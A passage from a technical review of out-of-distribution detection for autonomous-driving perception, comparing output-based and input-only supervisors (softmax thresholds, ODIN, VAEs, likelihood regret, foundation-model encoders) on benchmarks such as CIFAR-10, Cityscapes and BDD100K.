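| DenseNet-121 | 86.7 / 84.8 / 87.4 | 95.3 / 93.2 / 97.2 | 99.0 / 95.2 / 95.5 |
| VGG16 | 84.9 / 83.5 / 86.5 | 89.3 / 85.4 / 88.2 | 33.0 / 6.0 / 5.5 |
| WRN-28 | 87.6 / 87.5 / 89.1 | 88.8 / 84.4 / 83.5 | 97.7 / 95.6 / 99.8 |
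| WRN-40 | 86.5 / 85.4 / 87.8 | 89.5 / 86.5 / 89.4 | 83.8 / 87.5 / 83.5 |

Neither of the more elaborate methods reliably improves on the softmax threshold. ODIN has a higher AUROC than the threshold in six of the twelve cases. It is one or two points better on Tiny ImageNet with every network, but on the house numbers it is better only with DenseNet-121. Liang and colleagues reported much more consistent gains, and tuning is one likely reason for the difference. They tuned ODIN separately for each outlier set, whereas here each network had one temperature and step size for all three sets, chosen for the best average result. The search for these settings still used the outliers, so a developer who did not know them might get worse results.

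OpenMax beats the softmax threshold in only one case of twelve, although it had the higher AUROC in five of six cases in the earlier experiment. Henriksson and colleagues attribute the poor result to their scoring method. OpenMax makes a single decision based on whether the unknown class has the highest probability, while AUROC is calculated over every threshold on the largest probability. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how OpenMax would perform if developers used it as designed.

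### Noise that looks more familiar than the training images

VGG16's results on noise are the most worrying in the table. The AUROC was between 5.5% and 33%, far below chance, so this network's supervisors usually scored random noise as less anomalous than real photographs. With ODIN, catching 95% of the noise images required rejecting 99.8% of the inliers.

Henriksson and colleagues explain that the noise activated this network more strongly than the training images did, which fits the earlier point about large raw scores in ReLU networks. Reversing the anomaly score would turn 5.5% into 94.5%, but a developer would know to do this only after testing on noise. The reversed score would also fail on the other two outlier sets.

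Noise should be the easiest outlier to detect, and the other networks mostly detected it. Versions of VGG16 with accuracies between 85% and 92% did not show the problem either. It appeared in later epochs, as the network became more accurate, and the authors attribute it to overfitting. A good result on noise for one network may therefore not hold for another network or for a later version of the same one.

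### Retraining a supervised network

Across the 84 networks, accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well the supervisor performed. Among networks whose accuracies differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on the house-number dataset. For networks above 95% accuracy, a supervisor had to reject between 45% and 72% of inliers, depending on the network, to catch 95% of the outliers.

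Outdated settings could explain such swings for ODIN and OpenMax, which may need new settings whenever the network's parameters change. The softmax threshold method has no settings besides the threshold itself, and AUROC covers every threshold, so its swings must come from changes in how the network scores inliers and outliers. Training optimizes classification of CIFAR-10 images and doesn't constrain the scores for house numbers, so two networks can classify nearly every inlier the same way and still score outliers very differently.

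The size of the effect for a single product is less certain because the plots combine all four architectures. The authors note that on house numbers DenseNet-121 and WRN-28 did well while VGG16 and WRN-40 fell short, so some of the 20% may come from differences between architectures. A carmaker who retrains one architecture with the same recipe may see smaller swings, though VGG16's drop from 0.845 to 0.814 shows that results can also vary within one architecture when the recipe changes.

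An accuracy test is therefore not enough to release a retrained network in a vehicle software update. The supervisor also needs a new threshold and has to pass its own outlier tests again. A developer could also use AUROC to choose among equally accurate networks, which takes little extra work because training produces many checkpoints anyway. But that would be tuning on the test outliers, and the house-number and noise results show that performance on one outlier set can be a poor predictor of performance on another.

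Comparing CBPL across these studies requires particular caution. With VGG16, the softmax threshold and Tiny ImageNet, CBPL was 0.23 in the 2019 evaluation study, 0.46 in the third run of the next study and 0.41 in the extended study, although AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. Differences between the trained networks may explain part of the gap. The studies may also have treated correct answers on overlapping classes differently.

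### Objects cut out of driving images

CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide and show one centred object. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, came closer to driving by cutting road users and other objects out of two driving collections, KITTI and nuScenes, and training a VGG-13 classifier on each. Their outliers were photographs from ImageNet. They compared the softmax threshold with distances calculated from the raw scores, including the cosine similarity between an image's raw scores $v$ and the mean $\mu_c$ of the predicted class:

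$$\cos(v,\mu_c) = \frac{v\cdot\mu_c}{|v|\,|\mu_c|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two lists of scores point in the same direction. Suppose the mean scores for cars are (4, 2, 0.5). If fog lowers all three scores by 3, to (1, −1, −2.5), softmax gives the same output as before, but cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.06. If an unfamiliar image doubles the scores to (8, 4, 1), cosine similarity stays at 1 and does not detect the change. A measure computed from the scores before softmax can therefore recover some of the information that softmax loses, but which part depends on the measure.

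The researchers also changed the classifier's training. A second network generated artificial outliers near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier learned to give them equal probabilities for all classes. When inliers counted as the positives, cosine similarity with this training reached an AUPRC of 0.90 on KITTI, against 0.79 for softmax. When outliers counted as the positives, as they do in the framework by Henriksson and colleagues, softmax scored higher, at 0.95 against 0.90 for cosine similarity. Nitsch and colleagues consider the first measure central, and suspect that road users among the ImageNet photographs distorted the results for the second.

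The paper also reports detection accuracy at the best possible threshold. On KITTI, cosine similarity reached 89.6% and softmax 84.61%. Two other scores also reached exactly 84.61%, which suggests that this figure may be the share of outliers in the test, which a supervisor could match by rejecting everything.

Individual pictures show the difference between the two scores more clearly. On the specially trained nuScenes network, both scores rejected a beer bike, a pedal-driven bar found in some German cities. Only cosine similarity rejected a Viennese horse-drawn carriage, which the softmax output classified as a car with high confidence. Both examples are unfamiliar objects, and the tests did not cover fog or darkness.

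### Whole street scenes

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) moved to segmentation in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They used three networks already trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one built on the small MobileNet-v2 and one on the larger ResNet101. For each pixel, the supervisor calculated the Mahalanobis distance between its 19 softmax outputs and those of correctly labelled training pixels of the predicted class, with up to a million pixels per class.

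The test images came from three other collections: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, BDD100K from the United States and Israel, and A2D2 from south-eastern Germany. The researchers assumed that, for safety, the network's risk (again one minus the IoU) may not exceed 15% and its coverage must be at least 50% of the pixels. The table gives the percentage of pixels that the supervisor could still accept after reducing the risk to 15%.

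| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| KITTI-360, training part | 94.6 | 62.2 | 98.3 |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 86.2 | 46.4 | 93.5 |
| A2D2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Before any rejection, the networks had risks of 17.5% to 20% on the Cityscapes validation images, above the 15% limit. Rejecting 1% to 2% of pixels was enough to meet it. The networks also passed on KITTI-360, except for the MobileNet version, which fell just short of 50% coverage on the validation part. Every network failed on A2D2 and BDD100K.

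On A2D2, the ResNet version would have passed with a limit of 15.24%. On BDD100K, it would have needed a limit of 28.59% to keep half of the pixels. Its risk on BDD100K was about 43% without a supervisor, so rejection removed a good part of the risk, but not enough for a network that was wrong this often to meet the requirement.

The supervisor also got worse where the network did. Its AUROC on individual pixels was 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images, but between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K. A supervisor that reads a network's outputs has this problem because it relies on outputs from the network that is failing.

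For PSPNet, risk rose on several test sets as the supervisor became stricter. Henriksson and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, with the supervisor removing correctly classified pixels before misclassified ones. Tightening the threshold, the natural way to seek more safety, would have made the accepted pixels less reliable on these test sets. The authors suggest adding a requirement that risk must not rise as the supervisor becomes stricter.

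Some of the failures may have causes other than unfamiliar scenes. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, so a network can be marked wrong for following the labels it learned. KITTI-360, on which the networks did well, based its labelling on Cityscapes. But the networks did worst on BDD100K, whose 19 classes fully match those of Cityscapes. Some BDD100K cameras do not face forward, and its scenes also differ from those in Cityscapes. The study cannot separate the effects of labelling, camera direction and scene differences.

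Even the good results are optimistic because of how the thresholds were chosen. For each image, the researchers tried 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distances, then averaged the risk and coverage at each step over all images. The same step therefore corresponds to a different distance in each image. The researchers say this method of setting thresholds is infeasible online and shows the best possible performance. A vehicle would need a rule fixed before the drive, and its risk and coverage could be worse than those in the table.

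Coverage over a whole image also doesn't show which pixels were rejected. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills about 1% of a 752 by 480 pixel frame, so a supervisor could reject every pixel of the pedestrian and still have 99% coverage. Henriksson and colleagues point out that rejecting a prediction does not remove the hazard, and that the vehicle should proceed with caution. To do that, the planner has to know where the rejected pixels are and treat that part of the road as possibly occupied.

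## Experiments with supervisors that read only images

An input-only supervisor has no access to class scores, so developers train it on images alone. Some supervisors learn how probable an image is, or how to rebuild it from a compressed version. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns both. More recent supervisors often compare images using features from a large network pretrained for another purpose.

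### How a VAE scores an image

A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, two networks that learn together. Scoring an image takes four steps:

1. The encoder turns the image $x$ into a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a short list, the latent variable $z$.
2. The supervisor draws a value of $z$ from the bell-shaped distributions with those means and standard deviations.
3. The decoder turns $z$ back into an image, or more precisely into a probability distribution for each pixel value.
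4. The supervisor calculates how much probability the decoder gave to the actual pixels, and subtracts a penalty if the encoder needed an unusual $z$.

The list is much shorter than the image, so the encoder cannot copy every pixel. It has to use regularities in the training images, such as the position of the road and the colour of the sky.

The exact likelihood of an image under the model is an average over every possible $z$, which would take too long to compute. A VAE instead provides the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, write as

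$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution for this image, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution for the pixels, and $p(z)$ is a fixed standard normal distribution. Training raises this bound over all the training images.

The first term on the right is the reconstruction term. If the decoder gives a pixel's actual value a probability of 0.5, that pixel contributes $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. With a probability of 0.01, it contributes −4.6.

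The second is the regularisation term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard normal distribution. For one latent number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. A mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 give 0.17, while a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give 9.8. Including this term in the loss keeps the encoder from placing every training image in its own remote region of the latent space.

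The negative of the whole bound can serve as an anomaly score. Many supervisors instead use reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, which omits the regularisation term and the decoder's uncertainty. If the decoder predicts 100 for a pixel in a clear sky and for one in a tree, and both are actually 110, the squared error is 100 for each. But if the decoder gives a standard deviation of 2 for the sky and 20 for the tree, the log densities are −14.1 and −4.0, so the sky pixel is far more unusual under the likelihood-based score.

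With large images, the regularisation term may matter little. An image of 320 by 192 pixels in three colours has 184,320 values. Changing the log probability of each value by 0.0001 moves the total by about 18, which is more than the penalty for the very unusual latent number above.

### Sunny highway, fog and city streets

In their 2019 study, Henriksson and colleagues trained the VAE on simulated sunny highway images of 320 by 192 pixels. It reached an AUROC of 1 against both foggy highways and city streets when they used the negative of the lower bound as the anomaly score.

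The paper's text gives 8,413 training images and 787 sunny test images, but its table of datasets gives 7,629 and 788. The figure of 8,413 may be a total, since it is close to the sum of the table's two counts. The discrepancy is too small to change the CBFAD values of 0.50 and 0.62, which are the inlier shares of the two test sets.

In the plotted scores, the city images were closer to the sunny highway images than the foggy images were, and Henriksson and colleagues conclude that city streets are the harder case for this supervisor. AUROC does not show this difference because it does not depend on the size of the gap between scores.

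The test included no perception network, so the perfect separation does not show that such a network would fail in the fog or work on the accepted sunny frames.

The inliers were probably easy as well. The driving images form time series, and frames recorded a moment apart are nearly identical. If the researchers split neighbouring frames between the training and test sets, the sunny test images would nearly duplicate training images. Their framework also includes a harder dataset, DR(eye)VE, with real recordings of daylight driving as inliers and night or rain as outliers, but they report no VAE results for it.

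Henriksson and colleagues suggest another simulator test. A supervisor's decision should stay the same when the surrounding cars change colour, because colour does not make a traffic situation novel, but it should change in heavy fog if such fog is outside the intended operating conditions. A VAE could easily fail the colour part of this test, since its score depends on pixel values and repainting a lorry red changes many of them.

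### When outliers look more probable than training images

Other experiments show that a likelihood score can rank images in the wrong order. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network that calculates an image's density exactly. They reported this density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure therefore means a more probable image.

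The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per value, compared with 2.39 for the house numbers in SVHN. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that gives the unfamiliar house numbers an advantage of about 3,300 bits. Glow also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits when trained on pictures of clothing, and to house numbers when trained on faces. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, gave outliers higher likelihoods too. Stopping Glow's training early would not have helped, because the outliers had higher likelihoods throughout training.

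Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to the location and variance of the two datasets, together with the curvature of the model's density. A one-dimensional example shows how variance alone can give outliers higher densities than inliers. If inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the outliers lie close to the peak of the inlier density. Even a perfect model of the inliers then gives the outliers an average log density of −0.92, against −1.42 for the inliers. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model of the narrow distribution would give samples from the broad one very low densities. This matches the experiments, in which a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

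Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) offer a related explanation in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They argue that a generative model's likelihood depends too much on how simple an image is, so a smooth image gets a high likelihood whatever it shows. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found the same strong influence of complexity in diffusion models, a newer family that learns to remove noise from images. It proposes a corrected likelihood ratio for these models.

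This is a concern for driving because fog, snow on the road and a dirty lens all remove contrast and detail. The 2019 VAE gave foggy images much worse scores than sunny ones, even though these results alone suggest that a likelihood-based supervisor might accept fog. A plausible reason is that its training data was narrow. If every training image shows the same kind of clear highway, the model can learn tight limits for the colour of each region, and grey in place of sky falls well outside them. A VAE trained on varied real roads would have looser limits, so it may not match the perfect result.

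### Corrections to the likelihood

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by compressing each image with an ordinary lossless method such as PNG. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes it, the size of the compressed file in bits per dimension, $L(x)$, serves as the measure of complexity. With the log likelihood $\ell_M(x)$ in the same units, the anomaly score is

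$$S(x) = -\ell_M(x) - L(x)$$

Xiao and colleagues measured averages of 4.05 bits for CIFAR-10, 2.65 for house numbers and 9.38 for random noise with their own Glow model. If PNG needed 5.5 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph, 4.0 for a house number and 8.0 for noise, which it cannot compress, subtracting these values would give corrected scores of −1.45, −1.35 and 1.38. Both outliers, the house numbers and the noise, would then score higher than the CIFAR-10 inliers.

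Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, instead propose a test that rejects inputs whose likelihoods are either higher or lower than those of the training data. Unusually high likelihoods are suspect because, in many dimensions, almost no samples lie where the density is highest. If an image consisted of 3,072 independent standard normal values, the density would peak at the centre, but nearly every sample would lie about 55 units away from it. The test succeeded on several of the difficult dataset pairs, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it can only classify a batch of images as a whole. At 10 frames per second, a batch of ten camera frames takes a second to collect, and a car at highway speed travels about 30 metres in that time.

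Xiao and colleagues found that corrections developed for other models often fail on VAEs, and proposed likelihood regret as an alternative. The supervisor first calculates the lower bound for an image in the usual way. It then keeps the decoder fixed, adjusts the encoder (or just the means and standard deviations it produced) to fit this one image as well as possible, and calculates the bound again. Likelihood regret is the improvement:

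$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the lower bound, $\theta^*$ the trained decoder, $\phi^*$ the trained encoder and $\hat\tau(x)$ the best latent distribution for this image. The encoder has practised on images like the inliers, so there should be little left to improve for an inlier. For an outlier, its first attempt is probably poor and the improvement large. An image's simplicity affects both bounds, so much of its influence cancels.

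The table gives AUROC for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The background ratio is the VAE's likelihood divided by that of a second model trained on perturbed images.

| Outliers | Likelihood | Complexity correction (PNG) | Background ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
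| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.994 |
| Images of one colour | 0.258 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.974 |

Likelihood regret is the only score without a severe failure. Its weakest results are on scenes and faces, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to their textures being similar to those in CIFAR-10. These sets are also the closest to a driving supervisor's task, which is to tell photographs of one kind of scene from photographs of another. The last row also matters in practice, because a plain likelihood score would assign a higher likelihood to a uniform grey frame from a faulty camera than to a normal image. A simple check on brightness and contrast would catch that fault.

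The complexity correction's failure on noise deserves some caution. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the VAE's average rising by only 1.86 from CIFAR-10 to noise, too little to offset the rise in complexity. But they list an average of 5.98 bits for noise, and no model can average below 8 bits per value on independent, uniform 8-bit noise. The figure would fit natural-logarithm units (nats), where the minimum is 5.55, and they also call the difference "nats". If they subtracted a file size in bits from a likelihood in nats, the mismatch may account for part of the failure.

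Regret also depends on which parts of the VAE the supervisor may adjust. When Xiao and colleagues let it adjust the decoder as well as the encoder, AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.195, because a flexible decoder can learn to fit any single image. Adjusting only the encoder took up to 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as computing their likelihood estimate. At 10 frames per second, 0.3 seconds is three frame intervals, and these images had only one sixtieth as many values as those in the 2019 driving test.

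The same paper casts doubt on supervisors that use plain reconstruction error, which rely on outliers being hard to reconstruct. Its VAE, trained only on CIFAR-10, reconstructed images of house numbers surprisingly well.

### Input shift and perception error

Goyal, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, tried two of these scores on driving images and compared them with the errors of a perception network. The network estimated depth, the distance to whatever each pixel shows, so it produced no class probabilities for a supervisor to use. The images came from the CARLA simulator, according to a later summary by Henriksson and colleagues.

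The experiments compared three input-only supervisors. One used the reconstruction error of a VAE trained on data similar to the depth network's. Another used likelihood regret. The third, SSD, learned features from unlabelled images, then measured how far a new image's features lay from those of the training images. Reconstruction error could not separate inliers from outliers in all scenarios. Likelihood regret and SSD did fairly well, and both correlated strongly with the depth network's error.

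This evidence connects an input-only score to perception quality, which the 2019 VAE test did not do. Its usefulness depends on the source of the correlation. If clear frames have low scores and small errors while foggy frames have high scores and large errors, the correlation is strong even when the score cannot predict which clear frames will go wrong. Such a supervisor could recognise bad conditions but would miss failures in good ones.

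Lohdefink (2020), in *Self Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, obtained a better result from reconstruction, but for whole datasets. An autoencoder reconstructs the images of two datasets, and each dataset gets a histogram of reconstruction quality. The mismatch between the datasets is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one histogram into the other. Both this distance and the reconstruction quality correlated strongly with the change in a segmentation network's accuracy.

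The two findings are compatible because average reconstruction quality can differ clearly between two cities even when the values for individual frames overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. A developer could use the dataset measure to decide whether a network needs retraining before deployment in a new region, but the measure is less suited to triggering a safe response from one frame.

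### Features in place of pixels

SSD compares learned features, which can leave out pixel details that don't matter. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had already used this idea to check images for steering networks. Its method uses VGGNet, an existing image network, to extract features that describe each image's content and style, then reduces them to a few dimensions with principal component analysis. The supervisor rejects an image if its average distance to the training images exceeds a threshold.

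In the reduced space, rainy and snowy images formed clusters apart from the training images, while most sunny images mixed with them. The remaining sunny images would cause false alarms, and the separate clusters do not show how often the steering network fails on accepted images. DeepRoad also includes a test of the steering networks, in which the researchers used a generative network to turn sunny scenes into snowy or rainy ones and compared the steering angles before and after. They found thousands of inconsistencies in three networks, so such weather can affect the networks as well as the anomaly score.

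A supervisor that averages an image's distance over all training images can reject a familiar image before a strange one. Suppose 90% of the training images are open roads at position 0 on some feature scale and 10% are tunnels at position 10. A new tunnel image at 10 has an average distance of 9, while a strange image at 5, where there are no training images, has an average distance of 5. The supervisor would reject the tunnel first. Measuring the distance to the nearest group, or fitting a density with several peaks, avoids this.

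Zhang and colleagues also criticise an earlier tool, DeepTest, for simulating fog with a smoke effect that ignores distance, although real fog hides far objects more than near ones. Ferreira and colleagues report that most studies of changed conditions likewise add artificial disturbances to test images. A supervisor can score well on such images by detecting traces of the editing, so results on real weather are stronger evidence.

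### Pretrained encoders on driving images

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) replaces VGGNet, a small network by current standards, with vision foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied image collections. It tests four: CLIP, which learned to match images with text; DINO and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and Grounding DINO, which learned to find objects described in words. The supervisor uses only the part of each model that encodes images.

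The encoder turns a frame into a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers. In the most successful versions, the developer then fits either a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters or a normalising flow to the lists for the perception network's training images, here those of Cityscapes. The supervisor does not access the perception network, and fitting it requires no labels. Keser and colleagues use a few inliers and outliers to set the threshold, so a developer who wants to avoid assumptions about outliers would have to set it from a false-alarm rate.

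The table gives the percentage of outlier images that the supervisor accepted when it accepted 95% of the inliers. The results are for a normalising flow and one version of each encoder.

| Outliers | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road (Lost and Found) | 16 | 37 | 59 | 46 |
| Objects painted into Cityscapes images | 2 | 43 | 65 | 69 |
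| Light synthetic fog | 36 | 67 | 52 | 83 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0 | 21 | 9 | 54 |
| Synthetic drops on the lens | 0 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 35 | 22 | 58 | 58 |
| Real snow (ACDC) | 4 | 3 | 34 | 28 |

Grounding DINO did best overall, but it accepted more than a third of the images in light fog and in real rain. It detected synthetic rain perfectly, so testing only on synthetic rain would have hidden its errors on real rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the synthetic rain puts drops on the lens, while the real images show only wet surroundings.

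The benchmark counts every accepted foggy image as a failure, even if a perception network would still work on it. DINOv2's high figures may be partly due to features that change little with the weather. Such features would help a perception network but make it harder for a supervisor to detect the weather.

The density model matters about as much as the encoder. With Grounding DINO and light fog, the mixture model accepted 79% of the outliers and the flow accepted 36%. On real obstacles, CLIP did better with the mixture model than with the flow. This fits the earlier argument that a density score depends on how the data are encoded, so a developer has to test each combination of encoder and density model.

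More varied pretraining helped mainly with objects. Keser and colleagues compared CLIP's smaller ResNet-50 encoder with the same architecture trained only on ImageNet, using the mixture model for both. With CLIP, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.90 on real obstacles but fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on dense fog.

The figures for objects are also uncertain, because a score for the whole image does not show whether the obstacle or its surroundings caused the rejection. The painted-in objects control for this because the rest of the scene comes from Cityscapes, but the supervisor might react to traces of the painting. A rejection also does not give the planner the obstacle's location.

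Keser and colleagues then tested whether rejecting unfamiliar images improves perception. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a mostly German dataset, and ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset. They ranked the Indian images by the supervisor's score and kept the most familiar 75%, 50% or 25%. For a network with a ResNet-50 backbone, mean IoU rose from 43.6% on all images to 44.7%, 46.9% and 49.4% on these subsets. Two other networks gained 4.7 and 4.1 points when only 25% of the images were kept. The score therefore partly reflected how well the networks segmented the images, although the supervisor had no access to those networks.

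Discarding three quarters of the images lowered the risk, measured as one minus IoU, only from 56% to 51%, far above the 15% limit that Henriksson and colleagues assumed in their segmentation study. The mix of classes may also differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, which can change mean IoU by itself. The same supervisor rejected almost every Indian image at the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, so a vehicle using that threshold would have stayed in its fallback mode throughout.

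### Detectors from industry and language models

A supervisor that marks the unusual part of an image would give the planner more information. Visual anomaly detection methods, which manufacturers use to find product defects, learn only from normal images and flag deviations. *AD4AD* (2026) tested eight of these methods on AnoVox, a dataset built for road anomalies, and reports both failures and successes. It claims to be the first systematic evaluation of visual anomaly detection for driving. That is reasonable for this family of methods, but not for input-only supervision in general, given the earlier work with autoencoders and features.

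None of these scores is well suited to a scene in which every object is familiar but the combination is strange, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights. A perception network might correctly detect the lights, and the vehicle might brake for them. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) uses a vision-language model, a network that gives written answers to questions about images, to look for such semantic anomalies while the vehicle drives. The paper tests its layered method on real driving data, whereas earlier work relied on text descriptions and simplified simulations. It rejects end-to-end driving models as monitors because they are black boxes. A vision-language model is hardly easier to verify, but engineers can read the explanations it outputs and compare them with the image.

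## Direct comparisons and tests in simulated driving

The 2019 study by Henriksson and colleagues does not rank its two supervisors, because it tested them on different data. The softmax threshold had to separate small photographs of ten classes from other small photographs, while the VAE had to separate simulated sunny highways from fog and city streets. Swapping the tasks might have reversed the scores. A fair comparison uses the same inliers, outliers and protected network for both kinds of supervisor.

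### Sixteen supervisors on four kinds of difficult image

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, compared supervisors on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small greyscale images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used four kinds of image that can make a classifier fail. Invalid images belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a shoe given to a digit classifier. Corrupted images are ordinary test images with natural disturbances that don't change the correct label. Adversarial images contain small changes computed to make the network misclassify them, and ambiguous images fit two classes.

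Ambiguous images are rare in ordinary test sets. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 digits on which a classifier's softmax entropy was highest and judged only 18 of them to be possibly ambiguous. The rest were unreadable, or were clear digits that the network had failed to learn. The researchers therefore built a generator, AmbiGuess, which works in four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on two classes only, such as 3 and 8. A second network, the discriminator, forces the two classes into separate clusters of the latent space, centred for example at −3 and 3.
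2. Choose points in the gap between the clusters, favouring places where a small step changes the picture a lot, so that the pictures vary.
3. Decode each point into a picture. Near 0, the result can pass for either digit.
4. Use the discriminator to estimate the probability of each class, and keep a test picture only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

Training on only two classes keeps other digits out of the gap between them. In an ordinary autoencoder, the path from 0 to 7 may pass through the region for 4, where the pictures would be fours.

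A classifier trained partly on such pictures ranked the more probable digit first only 53% of the time but in its top two 98% of the time, as it should if the pictures are truly ambiguous. The generator also made mistakes. One picture meant to be ambiguous between 0 and 1 looks like a plain 0, and many clothing pictures are overlays, such as a shoe on a bag, that no camera would record.

The table gives AUROC for four of the 16 supervisors, first on digits and then on clothing. Weiss and colleagues averaged the results over four network architectures and five training runs.

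| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Entropy of an ensemble of 20 networks | 0.97 / 0.89 | not tested | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance in a hidden layer | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

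The VAE is the only one of the 16 that reads only the image. The softmax threshold did much better than the VAE on ambiguous images and worse on adversarial and corrupted ones, so their strengths mostly complement each other. The exception is the last column. The VAE recognised every picture of clothing among digits, but did no better than chance on digits among clothing. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on complex images also learns to rebuild simpler ones, which fits the earlier experiment where a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed house numbers well. The Mahalanobis supervisor scored 0.95 on the same digits, so developers who can read a hidden layer have a more dependable way to detect novelty.

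The VAE's poor result on ambiguous images is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers added 20,000 ambiguous pictures to the training data to make the ambiguous test pictures familiar. A supervisor that measures familiarity should then score about 0.5. This design isolates ambiguity, but developers of driving networks are unlikely to have that many ambiguous pictures. A classifier trained without them gave its two highest probabilities to the intended pair of digits for only 32% of the ambiguous test pictures, compared with 95% for classifiers trained with them. The test pictures were probably novel to that classifier as well as ambiguous.

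The Mahalanobis scores of 0.31 and 0.32 are harder to explain. They mean that the supervisor usually rated the generated ambiguous images as more typical than real ones, perhaps because images from a decoder vary less than real handwriting. If the two kinds of image were equally familiar, the scores would be near 0.5. Weiss and colleagues take the scores as confirmation that this supervisor detects only unfamiliar images, but that does not by itself explain why they are so far below 0.5.

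The results in the adversarial column depend on the attack used. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the top probability fairly low, so a softmax threshold can catch it. A stronger attack can push the wrong label's probability close to 100%, and the threshold then misses it.

Ambiguity also matters less for driving when the car should respond the same way to either label. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that could be a pick-up or an SUV. The planner should brake for either, so rejecting the frame gains nothing. Uncertainty about whether an object is a pedestrian or a signpost is more serious.

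### Counting errors instead of outliers

These scores count every image in a difficult set as one to reject, even if the network classifies it correctly. Guérin and colleagues object because a monitor is meant to stop wrong predictions, so they would judge it by whether it rejects those and accepts correct ones. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection, where a network's scope is the set of inputs for which its predictions are correct.

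Their simulated perfect outlier detector missed errors on familiar images. The researchers also ran six real supervisors on 54 combinations of network and outlier set. They tested statistically whether one supervisor in each pair was consistently better, once at detecting outliers and once at detecting errors, and the results differed. A supervisor called Outside-the-Box, which accepts an image only if the network's hidden values for it fall within ranges recorded in training, had the highest recall for errors but not for outliers, so a team that looked only at outliers would have had little reason to choose it for catching errors.

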